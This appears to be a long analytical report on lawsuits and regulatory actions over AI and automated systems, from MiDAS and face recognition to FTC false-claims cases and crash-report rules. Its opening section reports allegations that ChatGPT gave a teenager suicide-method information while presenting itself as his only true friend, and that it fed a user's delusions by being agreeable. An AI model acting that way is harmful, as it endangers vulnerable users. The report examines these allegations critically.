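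Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users were children.

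Although nine states have sued, the October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation filed in eight courts than to independent investigations that reached the same result. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions and whistleblowers' accounts, which deserve more weight than the number of plaintiffs.

### The dispute over causation

The states may be able to win on their main charge by proving that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, while the families have to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death. In California, the families would usually have to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a trivial one, but it need not be the only or main cause.

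The families rely mostly on chat logs. In most suicides, there is no word-for-word record of the advice the person received beforehand. The Raines say their logs show ChatGPT moving from helping their son, Adam, with homework to giving him information about suicide methods, while presenting itself as the only friend who fully understood him. If the sealed transcripts confirm this, ChatGPT plausibly contributed to his death. But even a complete log cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Growing distress may also lead someone to use a chatbot more, so heavy use could accompany decline even if the chatbot had no effect.

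OpenAI relies on the same log for its argument about prior illness, since Adam described his earlier suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. The order of events in Sewell's case is less helpful to a defendant, because a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder only after he had started using Character.AI. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. The app may have made him ill, or he may have been drawn to it because he was already becoming ill.

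Prior illness does not automatically defeat a claim, because defendants are generally responsible for the harm they cause even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable. In a suit reported in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drove him deeper into intense delusions he had shared with it. In his account, the disorder is part of the explanation because it made an agreeable chatbot dangerous. OpenAI could reply that people with bipolar disorder have such episodes without chatbots, and one man's log is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

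Some of OpenAI's other arguments can also be used against it. More than 100 referrals to help are evidence that it tried to protect Adam, but equally that its software had detected the risk more than 100 times. Misuse is usually a complete defence to a product liability claim only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI had built software to detect this kind of message. OpenAI's argument about influences outside the chat is stronger. The company argues that other people failed to respond to obvious signs of distress, and a jury could accept that as a cause without clearing ChatGPT.

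A family that proves a chatbot conversation contributed to a death must still connect the death to a defect in the product. As National Law Review points out, developers say they cannot trace a model's output to specific programming, so it may be impossible to identify the faulty part. Safeguards around the model are easier to argue about. The Raines, for instance, want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when a user discusses methods of self-harm. That would have stopped the replies they complain of, but experts will have to argue over whether it would have led Adam to seek help from a person or left him more alone.

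## Automated decisions about benefits, jobs, medical care and suspects

Families suing over a chatbot may never learn which part of the model produced a harmful reply. Some systems that make decisions about benefits, jobs, medical care and arrests are easier to examine, because people wrote their rules by hand. With others, outsiders have to infer the rules from the results, and the company may deny that its software decided anything.

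### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which, among other tasks, was used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. The best description of how it worked is in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo*, one of two long lawsuits over the system. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and sent a questionnaire when the two did not match. Claimants who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and the rest had 14.

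MiDAS then applied "logic trees", fixed chains of conditions that the agency had supplied. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant indicated that any false statement was unintentional. The software followed its instructions, but they were wrong because fraud requires intent and MiDAS was not programmed to assess it.

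The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had stopped drawing benefits ten months before the questionnaire appeared in her online account. She did not answer it, and she admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. When people did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency then took money from their wages.

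Even the original mismatch could be false, because employers often reported wages by quarter and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. A worker who earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $600 a week for all 13 weeks, including the seven without work. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a fault in importing data, which meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

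No one reviewed the case before the accusation went out. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review them, but the agency let MiDAS decide. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he too had recommended against the logic trees for fraud, without success. His testimony is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, which notes that it is unclear which of two directors he told.

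The director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month an official at the US Department of Labor wrote to her that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the department formally found that the practice had violated those regulations.

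### How often MiDAS was wrong

The most quoted error rate, 93%, comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's first review, which covered 22,427 automatic findings, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) puts the number of cases flagged over the whole period at 53,633, so the first review covered fewer than half of them. The agency later reviewed the rest and published the result in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

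| Findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| All automatic findings (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by MiDAS, then referred to an investigator (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The combined reversal rate for the last two rows is about 70%. If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the other automatic findings, so the early cases had a higher reversal rate than the rest. The best single figure for MiDAS acting alone is therefore 85%.

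A reversed finding did not always mean the claimant was entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to defraud anyone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives a different main reason for reversals. It attributes 72% of them to the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice the Department of Labor had by then disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of those claimants may have cheated, but the agency lacked adequate evidence.

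Retellings tend to overstate the number of victims. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, writes that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That matches the number of people whose cases the agency was reviewing in May 2017, and the agency later confirmed many of the findings. The final review covered 49,910 people but does not include the number who had a finding reversed.

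### What the Michigan courts decided

These reversal rates are strong evidence because the agency was correcting its own decisions and paying more than $20.8 million in refunds. The lawsuits established less. In *Cahoo*, the trial judge refused to certify a class, which left a handful of individual claims. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ended the case against two agency supervisors. According to the opinion (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw), the four remaining plaintiffs had all received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. The judges held that no earlier case had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful, and they expressly left open whether it was. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

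The other suit began with Grant Bauserman, whom the agency accused of fraud in December 2014. It demanded $19,910 and seized his tax refund while his protest was pending, but later declared its decision "null and void" and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could claim damages from the state for such treatment if they proved their allegations. The state settled for $20 million, so the claimants never had to prove them. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that the settlement received final approval that January. Carr counts about 3,000 people in the class, so the average payment was at most about $6,700.

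In the same announcement, the agency's director said the suit had exposed the limitations of the computer system. The director was wrong to attribute the failure to the system, because an agency witness had testified in *Cahoo* that the agency alone controlled the logic trees, which a contractor then turned into code.

MiDAS was a rule-based system that did not learn from past cases, and the judge in *Cahoo* called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The AI Incident Database includes it, which makes sense in a collection of harm from automated decisions. It doesn't belong in a study of machine learning, because its 85% figure measures the agency's rules, not how accurately a trained model would detect fraud. It is still good evidence of what can happen when an organisation lets software accuse people without review, and a trained model could be used the same way.

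### Face recognition in Rite Aid's stores

From 2012 to 2020, the American drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts or other crimes. The software compared shoppers with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people. It turned each face into a list of numbers and reported a match when two lists were similar enough. According to the FTC's account of its December 2023 complaint, many of the watchlist photos were of poor quality, including stills from security video and pictures from employees' phones. A vendor had warned Rite Aid that an entry without a good photo "is not useful".

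Alerts went to employees' phones and, for most people on the list, told employees to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The FTC's complaint alleges that employees also searched shoppers and accused them of crimes in front of friends and family, in numerous instances because of a false match.

The complaint's best evidence of error is where the matches occurred. In one five-day period, the system matched a single photo more than 900 times in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle, and no one person could have made all those visits. Staff in the Bronx added another photo in May 2020. It produced over 1,000 alerts in a few months, nearly 5% of the system's total, and 99% of the photo's alerts came from the Los Angeles area.

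A long watchlist makes false alerts likely even if each comparison is very accurate. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, and the list has N entries, the chance that an innocent shopper triggers an alert is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^N

With an invented error rate (f) of one in a million per comparison and 20,000 entries on the list (N), a shopper who isn't on the list has about a 2% chance of being wrongly matched. If one shopper in 1,000 is really on the list and the system always recognises them, 100,000 shoppers will set off about 100 correct alerts and 2,000 false ones. Better photos would reduce f, and comparing shoppers only with people suspected in nearby stores would reduce N.

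Rite Aid's actual rate of false matches is unknown, and according to the FTC this is partly the company's fault. Rite Aid had not asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy, even though the vendor's terms disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. It also did not track false matches. Employees were supposed to report them in a later system with a "bad match" button, but Rite Aid did not enforce this.

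According to the FTC's press release, false matches were also more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. Software that is less accurate for some faces would produce this pattern, and so would worse photos from the stores with more false matches. The press release does not separate these two causes, which have different remedies.

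These are all still allegations. Rite Aid said that it fundamentally disagreed with them and that the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. But it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security purposes and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The alert figures appear to be counts from the system's logs, which would make them harder to dispute than the FTC's wider claim that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable care.

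### The arrest of Robert Williams

A false match is more serious when the police act on it. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a dim still from the security video against a database that included driving licence photos. Such a search returns the most similar faces in the database, ranked by similarity, whether or not the thief is among them. The results here included an old licence photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft.

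Detroit detectives put that photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

The line-up was a poor human check on the software. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness comparing six faces with the same video was likely to choose him too. An independent check would have used other evidence, such as where Williams was at the time of the theft.

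Williams sued Detroit in 2021 and settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and changes to police procedure. The city's police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a line-up that follows directly from one. Officers must receive training on the technology, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department must also audit the cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

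The settlement left the legal claims undecided, but the main facts were hardly in dispute. The county prosecutor had apologised, and the police chief at the time had called the detective work sloppy. An error rate can't be calculated from this case, because nobody has published the number of searches that led to correct arrests. Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff also sued the city of Detroit over arrests that followed face-recognition matches, and prosecutors had dropped the charges against both.

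### Two hiring cases

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The input that mattered was the date of birth. According to the EEOC, the rule turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in 2020.

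The rule came to light because one rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later birth date and got an interview. Only the date had changed, so very little else could explain the different result. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing, so the rule is formally still an allegation, though the evidence for it is unusually good. The alleged rule compares a birth date with a cut-off, which is even simpler than MiDAS, although headlines called this the first AI discrimination settlement.

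Workday, the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, sells a platform that many large employers use to receive and screen job applications. The rule its software uses to screen them, if there is a single one, is not public. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. The timing is good evidence that the rejection was automated, but it only weakly supports the discrimination claim, because a program could have rejected him that quickly for lacking a required qualification.

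In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She let Mobley argue disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice excludes a protected group more often without good reason. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. The standard at that stage is low, and she did not decide whether the tools disadvantage anyone. Workday denies they do, and says employers set the criteria and make the decisions.

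Proving the effect will be difficult, because Workday's customers hire for very different jobs. Suppose one employer passes half of all applicants and another passes a tenth, and both treat age groups equally. If 80% of older applicants apply to the second employer, 80% of younger ones apply to the first, and the rest apply to the other, 18% of older applicants will pass overall and 42% of younger ones. The combined figures would suggest severe discrimination where there was none. Combining results can also hide real discrimination. The plaintiffs will therefore need results for comparable jobs, and plaintiffs in AI cases often struggle to obtain a company's models and logs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes the case as ongoing.

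Rulings on such questions are uncommon. Yu, Hutson and colleagues classed fewer than 5% of federal opinions on AI as concerning discrimination or bias.

### A prediction of recovery time

*Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which Cen and colleagues also list as ongoing, is about care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, runs private plans within Medicare, the public insurance for older people. A subsidiary used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients. The families who sued in 2023 allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the estimated days ran out, whatever the patient's doctors advised. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days of therapy, and that his family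 then spent about $150,000 on his care.

An accurate average for similar patients can still be wrong for one of them. If patients like Lokken need 20 days on average, many of them need more. Ending payment on day 20 would deprive those patients of care even though the prediction worked as designed.

The complaint alleges that the program has a 90% error rate. This figure has spread as widely as MiDAS's 93%, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest is probably lower. The Michigan agency, by contrast, reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed.

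UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue breach of contract. In its plan documents, UnitedHealth had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The families could therefore win by proving that nH Predict had replaced the judgement of those staff and doctors, without proving how often the program was wrong.

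Academic summaries sometimes treat plaintiffs' allegations as proved. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) collected 31 American lawsuits and reported harms involving AI in health care. They write that insurers' tools "overruled the physician determination", but this is only what the plaintiffs allege. They also count *Lokken* twice because it appears in both litigation databases they searched. Their broader observation is sound: all 11 legal entries about clinical decisions concern tools used by states, insurers and other outsiders rather than by doctors themselves.

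### Reviews that existed only on paper

| System | Input | Decision rule | Error | Missing check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Wage reports, claimants' answers | Mismatch plus silence or certain answers means fraud | 85% of automatic findings reversed | Someone to judge intent | Agency's own review, federal finding, settlement |
| Rite Aid | Shoppers' faces, watchlist photos | Alert if similar enough | Thousands of false matches, alleged | Accuracy tests | Complaint and settled order |
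| Detroit police | Still from a video | List of the most similar faces | Arrest of the wrong man | Independent evidence | Settlement, officials' admissions |
| iTutorGroup | Date of birth | Reject women from 55, men from 60 | Over 200 rejections, alleged | Review of the rule | Settlement without admission |
| Workday | Job applications | Not public | Unequal effect, alleged | Disputed | Pending |
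| nH Predict | Patient's details, earlier cases | Estimated days of care | Payment ended too early, alleged | A doctor's own decision, alleged | Pending |

MiDAS and iTutorGroup's software carried out their instructions exactly, so greater accuracy would not have helped. The errors at Rite Aid and in Detroit were statistical, and better images or testing could have made them rarer. A single case is also better evidence about a fixed rule than about a statistical error. Once iTutorGroup's rule is known, one rejection is enough to show that every woman of 55 who applied was rejected, while one false match in Detroit reveals almost nothing about the next search.

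In several of these cases, having a person involved before the harm occurred was not much of a safeguard. Michigan's staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees as MiDAS. The reversal rate for cases that went to an investigator was 44%, about half the rate for automatic findings, which suggests that people caught some errors. But 44% is still very high, and the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

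It can even be unclear whether a person took part at all. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in *Cahoo*. The log marked each step "batch", the label for automatic processing, and showed the steps taking place within seconds of each other, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. (Mendyk is not a clear example of an innocent victim. She conceded that she had reported the wrong wages, by mistake in her account, and later signed a settlement admitting fraud.)

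Health insurers face similar allegations. A suit against Cigna claims that its doctors rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The *Lokken* complaint alleges that UnitedHealth's staff had a target of keeping stays within 1% of nH Predict's estimate. If the target applied to each patient, a reviewer could have added less than five hours to an estimated 20-day stay.

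Even CSG's proposal for MiDAS, which would have put an examiner in charge of every case, made it easier to agree with the system than to disagree. An examiner could have accepted the system's recommendation and closed the case, but would have needed a manager's approval to disagree.

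## Enforcement against false claims about what AI products can do

Michigan's unemployment agency had written the rules that MiDAS followed, but a school that buys a weapons scanner or a hospital that buys software to write clinical notes depends largely on what the seller tells it. In the United States, the FTC and state attorneys general can act when a seller's claims are false or unsupported, even if the product has not hurt anyone.

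### What the regulator has to show

Under the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. In its AI cases, the FTC often alleges that a claim was either false or "not substantiated at the time the representation was made". A company can therefore break the law by making a claim without good evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true. The agency's other main charge, unfairness, which it brought against Rite Aid, is harder to prove because it requires actual or likely substantial injury.

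Sellers must also be able to back up claims they may not have meant to make. Ferguson (2024), an FTC commissioner who became chairman the next year, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a company using an ambiguous word must be able to back up every reasonable reading of it.

These records therefore measure the gap between advertising and performance. A poor product will not appear in them if its seller describes it honestly, while a fairly good one may appear because of one exaggerated number. The five cases that follow all ended in settlements, so no court has tested the allegations.

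### Workado and IntelliVision: claims against published tests

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure was for academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and their model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

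Accuracy covers human and AI texts together, whereas the 53.2% covers AI texts alone. In a press release, the FTC mixed them up and gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, which the complaint does not specify, the share of human texts that the model classified correctly was

2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

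Such a tool would miss nearly half of all AI text but wrongly flag only about 4% of human writing. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the human writing, so the FTC's description of the tool in its complaint as barely better than a coin toss is fair only for customers who submit only AI text, to find out whether a detector would catch it. The FTC also warns that such tools can lead teachers to wrongly accuse students of cheating. On these figures, wrongly flagging human writing was the rarer error, but a teacher who checked 100 honest essays would still accuse about four students.

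Under the settlement, Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must also describe that evidence on the product's web pages, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). If Workado had posted such a description earlier, a customer could have read that the tests used research abstracts and spotted the problem.

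IntelliVision's face recognition software lets people unlock home security systems by scanning their faces. The company claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and that it was trained on millions of faces. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* compares these claims with public tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory to which the company had submitted its algorithms. The algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 they were not among the 100 best at recognising that two photos show the same person. The training images came from about 100,000 people, and the company had used software to produce variants of those images.

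The complaint does not give error rates, so it is weak evidence of how well the software worked. A product outside the top 100 may still make few mistakes if the whole field is accurate. NIST has found unequal error rates in many other companies' algorithms, but a company that never promised zero bias would not face this charge. Ferguson supported the bias count but stressed that he was not defining bias. A reasonable customer could take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates, and IntelliVision could not show that its error rates were equal.

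### Evolv and DoNotPay: no error rate at all

Evolv makes walk-through scanners for schools, hospitals and stadiums. In its November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company promised its AI would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The BBC had already investigated these claims and reported that they were false.

The FTC's best-known example against Evolv is a seven-inch knife that one of the company's scanners reportedly missed in October 2022. Someone then used the knife to stab a student. One missed knife disproves a claim to detect all weapons, but it is poor evidence of how many weapons the scanners miss, because nobody knows how many went through unnoticed. Evolv had scanners in more than 800 schools, so the several misses that the FTC lists could come from a good detector or a bad one.

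School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Such a scanner raises an alarm when a signal passes some threshold, so lowering the threshold to catch more knives also triggers more alarms for laptops and water bottles. The FTC did not define the 50% in its press release. It more likely means that about half of the people who walked through set off a false alarm than that half of the alarms were false, because then the other half would have found weapons, which is hard to believe. On the more likely reading, a school of 1,000 pupils would have had to stop about 500 of them every morning.

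It is also unclear how much the AI added. In a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC alleges that the scanners detect only metal and calls the difference from a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction". The settlement banned misleading claims about the scanners, but not the scanners themselves, and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing.

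DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* alleges that the company never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer and employed no lawyers to check the documents it produced. A subscriber who wanted to sue for assault could give the chatbot only a short phrase about the incident. If the subscriber typed more in response to a final question, the chatbot answered with an irrelevant message about profile settings. The service then produced a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court.

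Subscribers complained that documents were unfit for use, but nobody measured how often they were. The FTC's complaint therefore shows at most that DoNotPay had no evidence for this claim. The FTC makes a stronger allegation about another feature, which was supposed to check a small firm's website for hundreds of legal violations, given only the owner's email address. It alleges that the feature did not do this. DoNotPay's software included a connection to ChatGPT, but the FTC does not blame ChatGPT for any particular letter, so the case is not evidence about language models. The company paid $193,000 and, under the FTC's final order, may not claim to perform like a real lawyer without sufficient evidence.

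### Pieces Technologies and the rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which are the same number. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement over these claims. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company paid no penalty, denied any wrongdoing and objected that the announcement misrepresented the agreement.

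The Texas Attorney General's press release says that an investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", but later makes the much weaker claim that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". Texas did not announce a rate of its own, so the record does not establish how often the software made things up.

A rate this low depends on what the company counts as severe. Someone has to draw a line between an invented allergy, which could kill a patient, and an invented hobby, which is harmless. Pieces told Fierce Healthcare that it was developing a risk classification for hallucinations because the industry lacked one. In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. D Magazine later left out the word "severe" and reported that just 0.1% of the summaries had errors of any kind.

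The unit matters too. If "per 100,000" refers to individual statements, and a summary contains 20 of them, one summary in 5,000 would have a severe error. Pieces Technologies also listed human supervision among its methods in its 2023 announcement. If people corrected drafts before anyone counted the errors, the rate is for the model and its reviewers combined, and a hospital relying on the model alone would see more errors.

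Someone must then check enough summaries to show that severe errors are rare. If these errors occur independently with probability p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)^n. A reviewer who finds none must have checked about 3/p summaries to be 95% confident that the rate is below p. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 summaries, which would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work at five minutes each.

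Published studies are far smaller. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes one that collected detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries from a different setting. Doctors rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. By the same formula, zero in 100 rules out severe error rates above about 3%, but it is consistent with a true rate of either one in 100 or one in 100,000.

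A company can easily get a large sample by counting only the errors that users report, but it then misses the errors that nobody notices. Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. If one in 10,000 contained a severe error, there would be 540 such errors. If busy doctors reported one in 20 of them, the company would have 27 reports and a measured rate of one in 200,000. That is half its advertised limit, while the true rate would be ten times the limit. There is no public evidence that Pieces counted this way.

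The advertised rate also fell quickly. The headline of the 2023 announcement put it at "<.001", meaning a proportion below one in 1,000, and the later figure was 0.001%, a hundred times lower. The software may have improved that much, as the company had said it was improving rapidly, or someone may have added a percent sign by mistake. A published method would settle the question. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agreement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

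### Frauds in which the AI was missing

In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in its first prominent cases of "AI washing", or exaggerating the use of AI. Delphia had told clients and the public that its AI used clients' own data, such as their spending, to pick investments. According to the SEC's order, the firm had never built that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts, claims the SEC also considered false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

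The accusations over the shopping app Nate are more extreme. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. Even a conviction would provide no evidence about how shopping software fails, because prosecutors say people placed the orders.

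Such cases are frauds about AI, and anyone compiling AI failures should code them separately. Counting Delphia as a failure of financial AI would add a case in which no algorithm had made a bad investment. A workable test is whether the advertised system existed and performed the advertised task at all. IntelliVision's software passes because it recognised faces, and Workado's passes because it classified text. Nate's fails if the indictment is right. DoNotPay has to be split, because its letter-writing service existed but its website checker, as advertised, allegedly did not. Evolv is also borderline, since its scanners detected metal but may have relied little on AI to do so.

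### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr sells a writing assistant whose features included drafting customer reviews. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the tool's reviews contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed. In one test, a user entered only the name of a replica Gucci handbag, and the tool recommended it as "a perfect companion". A language model given only a product name has to invent any experience it describes. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of RYTR LLC*. In December 2024 the commission approved a consent order banning Rytr from offering a review-writing service. Ferguson and another commissioner dissented.

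A year later the commission, by then made up of Ferguson and one new member, cancelled the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* describes this as the agency's first step to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Under the plan, the FTC had to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

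In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners relied on the 2024 complaint and reported no new tests of the product. They noted that the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of customers using reviews to deceive people. They also found that it did not adequately allege substantial injury. Ferguson had made much the same argument in his 2024 dissent, before the plan existed, so the reversal reflects both an old legal disagreement and a new majority.

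The FTC's order against Rytr would appear in a count of orders against AI companies in early 2025, but not in a count of those in force a year later, whether or not the tool still invents details. The commissioners did not dispute that it had done so. They objected that inventing details in a draft is not illegal by itself, so the 2024 examples are still equally good evidence about the software. A database can keep them by recording what the agency observed separately from whether it considered the conduct unlawful, with a date for each.

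The reversal does not undermine the other FTC cases, because the FTC had accused Rytr of supplying a tool for deception, while the other cases were about companies' claims for their own products. In the same order, the commissioners promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example.

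## Automated vehicles: recalls, verdicts and compulsory crash reports

Nobody knows how many weapons Evolv's scanners missed, partly because nobody had to count them. In the United States, by contrast, companies that make or run automated vehicles must report certain crashes to the government whether or not anyone sues. Most other AI companies have no such duty, so automated vehicles have the fullest official record of any AI product. For at least one company, it is also possible to calculate crashes per mile driven.

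### The federal order on crash reports

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued its standing order on crash reports in 2021. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators named in it and covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving under certain conditions. A "Level 2" driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

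Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road if its system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash, even if the system switched off just before impact. The company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Their operators must also file monthly reports on lesser crashes, generally those with more than $1,000 of damage. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

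Companies must report even allegations they have not verified, so a crash report is weaker evidence than a finding. A report also does not mean that the automation caused the crash.

The current version took effect in June 2025 and relaxed several rules. Companies previously had one day to report serious crashes, and robotaxi operators had to report almost any physical contact. The amendment also dropped towing as a trigger for Level 2 systems and ended most duplicate reports. These changes make it hard to compare totals from before and after the amendment. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged 78% of them too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore be due entirely to the new threshold.

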